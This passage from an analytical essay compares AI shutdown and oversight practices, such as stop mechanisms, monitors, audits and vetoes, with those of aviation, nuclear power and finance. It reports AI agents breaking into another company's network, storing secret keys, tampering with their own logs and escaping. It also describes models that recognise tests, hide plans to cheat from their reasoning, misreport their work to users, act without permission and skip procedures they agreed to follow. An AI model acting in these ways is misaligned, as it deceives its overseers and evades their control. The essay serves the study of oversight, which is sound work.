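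These scores would be hard to compare across companies, which train on different data and divide text into pieces differently. Perplexity can also miss improvements that come from later training in reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the sample is private. The link between perplexity and harm is weaker still, because nobody can calculate the perplexity at which a model will break into another company, the way engineers can calculate the pressure at which a pipe will burst.

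A limit on what an AI system does may be more practical for now. Whether an agent in a sealed sandbox has contacted the internet is a yes-or-no question, so a company can require a halt whenever one does. OpenAI's August rule on breaches of critical security boundaries works roughly like this. Its weakness is that it applies only after a model has misbehaved.

Westover suggests limits that would apply earlier, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power companies use for it. Inspectors could measure computing power, but a cap would restrict harmless research along with dangerous research. A limit on something easy to measure can also miss the danger, as the NRC's leak limit did at Davis-Besse.

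### What a safe halt requires

An aircraft is safe once it has landed, and a reactor is safe once staff can keep it cool. In finance, cancelling every order stops new trades, but Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted shares to sell. For AI, the safe state depends on what is being stopped.

A training run is usually the easiest to stop. No customer depends on the unfinished model, and engineers can save a copy and resume later, as OpenAI did after its 11-day pause. But stopping the model doesn't remove what its agents have left elsewhere, such as the secret keys they stored in July, and the saved copy is worth stealing. Before the run is safe, staff have to cancel the agents' credentials, search for anything they installed and secure the copy.

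An agent that a company's own staff use is harder to stop, because it may be halfway through a job. An agent that stops while moving a database could leave half the records in the old system and half in the new one. The company needs a list of the agent's unfinished tasks and a way to complete or reverse them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such halt, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. It built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

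These halts may become riskier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Switching off all the models could then remove the defence along with the threat. Nuclear operators face a similar choice about whether to shut down when safety equipment breaks in a running reactor.

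A product on sale is the hardest to halt, because customers may have built it into a hospital's records system or a company's payroll. Control Room does not cover such products. OpenAI says its customer services run on more centralised systems, which have their own arrangements for withdrawing a model (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, 2026). A company could reduce the disruption by keeping an older model ready as a replacement, or by disabling only the dangerous functions. Neither would work for a model whose files the public can download, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

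A company can stop a product much more easily before anyone depends on it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes her comments and reports that Sam Altman described the cancelled release as part of the normal course of business. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so the decision had little effect on them.

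### Systems that change between checks

Regulators approve an aircraft type on the basis that later aircraft will match the design and that the manufacturer will report changes. The industry doesn't always manage this, as the changes to MCAS and the Nimrod showed.

An AI model changes continuously during training, so Monday's test results may not apply to Friday's version. After release, a company can change the model's tools and instructions without changing the model itself, and customers find new uses for it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Checks just before release are therefore too late for some of them.

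Auditors could partly make up for this by recording a digital fingerprint of the exact model and settings they tested, which would show whether the same version was still running. OpenAI's guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected training as soon as someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This is much like an airworthiness directive, except that the company, rather than a regulator, gives the order.

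### Monitors, and systems that can recognise a test

The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators about the relief valve, but the valve could not affect the light. AI monitors, by contrast, depend partly on what the monitored model writes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately describe its goals. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

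Training can make this worse. If a grading program reads the chain of thought and penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. The company also uses activation classifiers, programs that check a model's internal calculations for warning signs as it produces each piece of text. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases, including what the model did with its tools. Records of actions are probably the best substitute for a gauge, because an agent cannot send a file to another company without creating some network traffic.

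AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Robinson warns that a model could behave well in an alignment test and quite differently in real use. One precedent is the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

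This could greatly weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent, realistic tests. If it behaves the same way in use, an auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the model recognised 990 of the tests and behaved well only for that reason. The auditor would see the same 1,000 passes, but only the other ten would be evidence of how the model behaves in use. Ten passes show, with the same confidence, only that it fails less than about 26% of the time.

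OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. This is sensible, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Auditors should also examine random samples of real work. Checks on auditors' readings in Gujarat were similarly useful because the auditors didn't know which readings someone would repeat.

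### Records that AI agents write or review

Unlike a pump or a door plug, an AI agent can write the log of its own work and, as in July, tamper with it. A company may also use other agents to review the log.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can change them afterwards, such as in write-once storage. This prevents later edits, but it also preserves any false record the agent wrote in the first place. Software that the agent cannot control therefore has to make the original record.

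*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow a procedure after agreeing to it. In one task, the user asked the model to open files one at a time. The model agreed, then processed them all in a single batch. In 60 sessions under the default conditions, none of the six models followed the procedure. But when instructed to produce an audit trail, models complied 97% of the time. If that result holds up, models will readily produce the records a procedure calls for without following the procedure.

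The study has serious weaknesses. It is a preprint by one author, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. The headline compliance rate of 0% depends on the models having a batch tool, and it rose to about 75% when Shin removed the tool. The paper lists nine transcript raters in one place and ten in another. Reading files in a batch may also be a harmless shortcut. The study is reasonable evidence that an agent's claim to have followed a procedure needs checking against a separate log, but it cannot show how often current models ignore procedures.

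### People who can judge, and people who can stop

Nuclear operators and pilots train for years, partly in simulators, but the operators at Three Mile Island still misread their instruments, and the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not understand what the rust meant. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. Bad arrangements make the overseer responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

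Few people have experience judging what an advanced AI agent is doing, and it may become impossible. OpenAI's leaders argue that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

One substitute is to require less judgement, as OpenAI's August rule does by making a pause the default after a serious alert. The September guidelines go further by calling for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The drawback is more false alarms, which may tempt staff to raise the threshold, as Citigroup's staff did. Companies could also plant fake incidents among the real alerts and measure how many the staff catch.

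Even a capable overseer needs the power to act against the company's commercial interest. Captains and regulators have this power by law, though the NRC did not use it at Davis-Besse. OpenAI tries to create a similar power inside the company through its guidelines. 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague who did not help write the safety case must write a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

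Letting any one person veto a decision is a much stronger protection than a majority vote. At the NRC's meeting on Davis-Besse, three people voted for a shutdown order, and under a veto rule one vote would have been enough. But everyone with a veto at OpenAI works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. An outside assessor with a veto would have authority closer to that of an offshore regulator.

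Competition makes any veto harder to use. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. But if the companies control it, it will not be independent of their interest in revenue.

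### How much time a faster stop would save

OpenAI's new stop mechanism takes up to 35 seconds, and the July attack shows how much that speed would matter. The table uses the earlier division into detection, decision and shutdown, and measures time from the start of the break-in on 11 July.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July attack, as it happened | 8 days | Less than a day | About 4 days | About 12 days |
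| July attack, with an immediate decision and a 35-second stop | 8 days | None | 35 seconds | 8 days and 35 seconds |
| August rule with a 35-second stop, if staff use all the time allowed | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 1 hour |

In the second case, the 35-second shutdown takes up only about 0.005% of the eight days. Stopping that quickly would have been a real improvement on the four days OpenAI needed, but it would still have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

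The agents needed less than 13 hours to take over parts of Hugging Face's network. If staff had taken 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop the agents, OpenAI would have had to detect the break-in within about 12 and a half hours to have a chance of preventing this. Staff could meet every deadline in the August rule and still be too late, because its first 30 minutes begin when the monitoring system detects a concern, not when the fault starts.

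The result also depends on which fault is timed. An internal team noticed about two weeks after agents began using the message board, but nobody took the service offline until July, so for that earlier fault the decision took longer than detection.

Detection would not necessarily take eight days now, because OpenAI has changed its monitoring since July and detected the September escape within minutes. In August the company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It is also trying to eliminate the 35-second delay, which 凤凰网 attributes to temporary storage of the permissions that Control Room checks.
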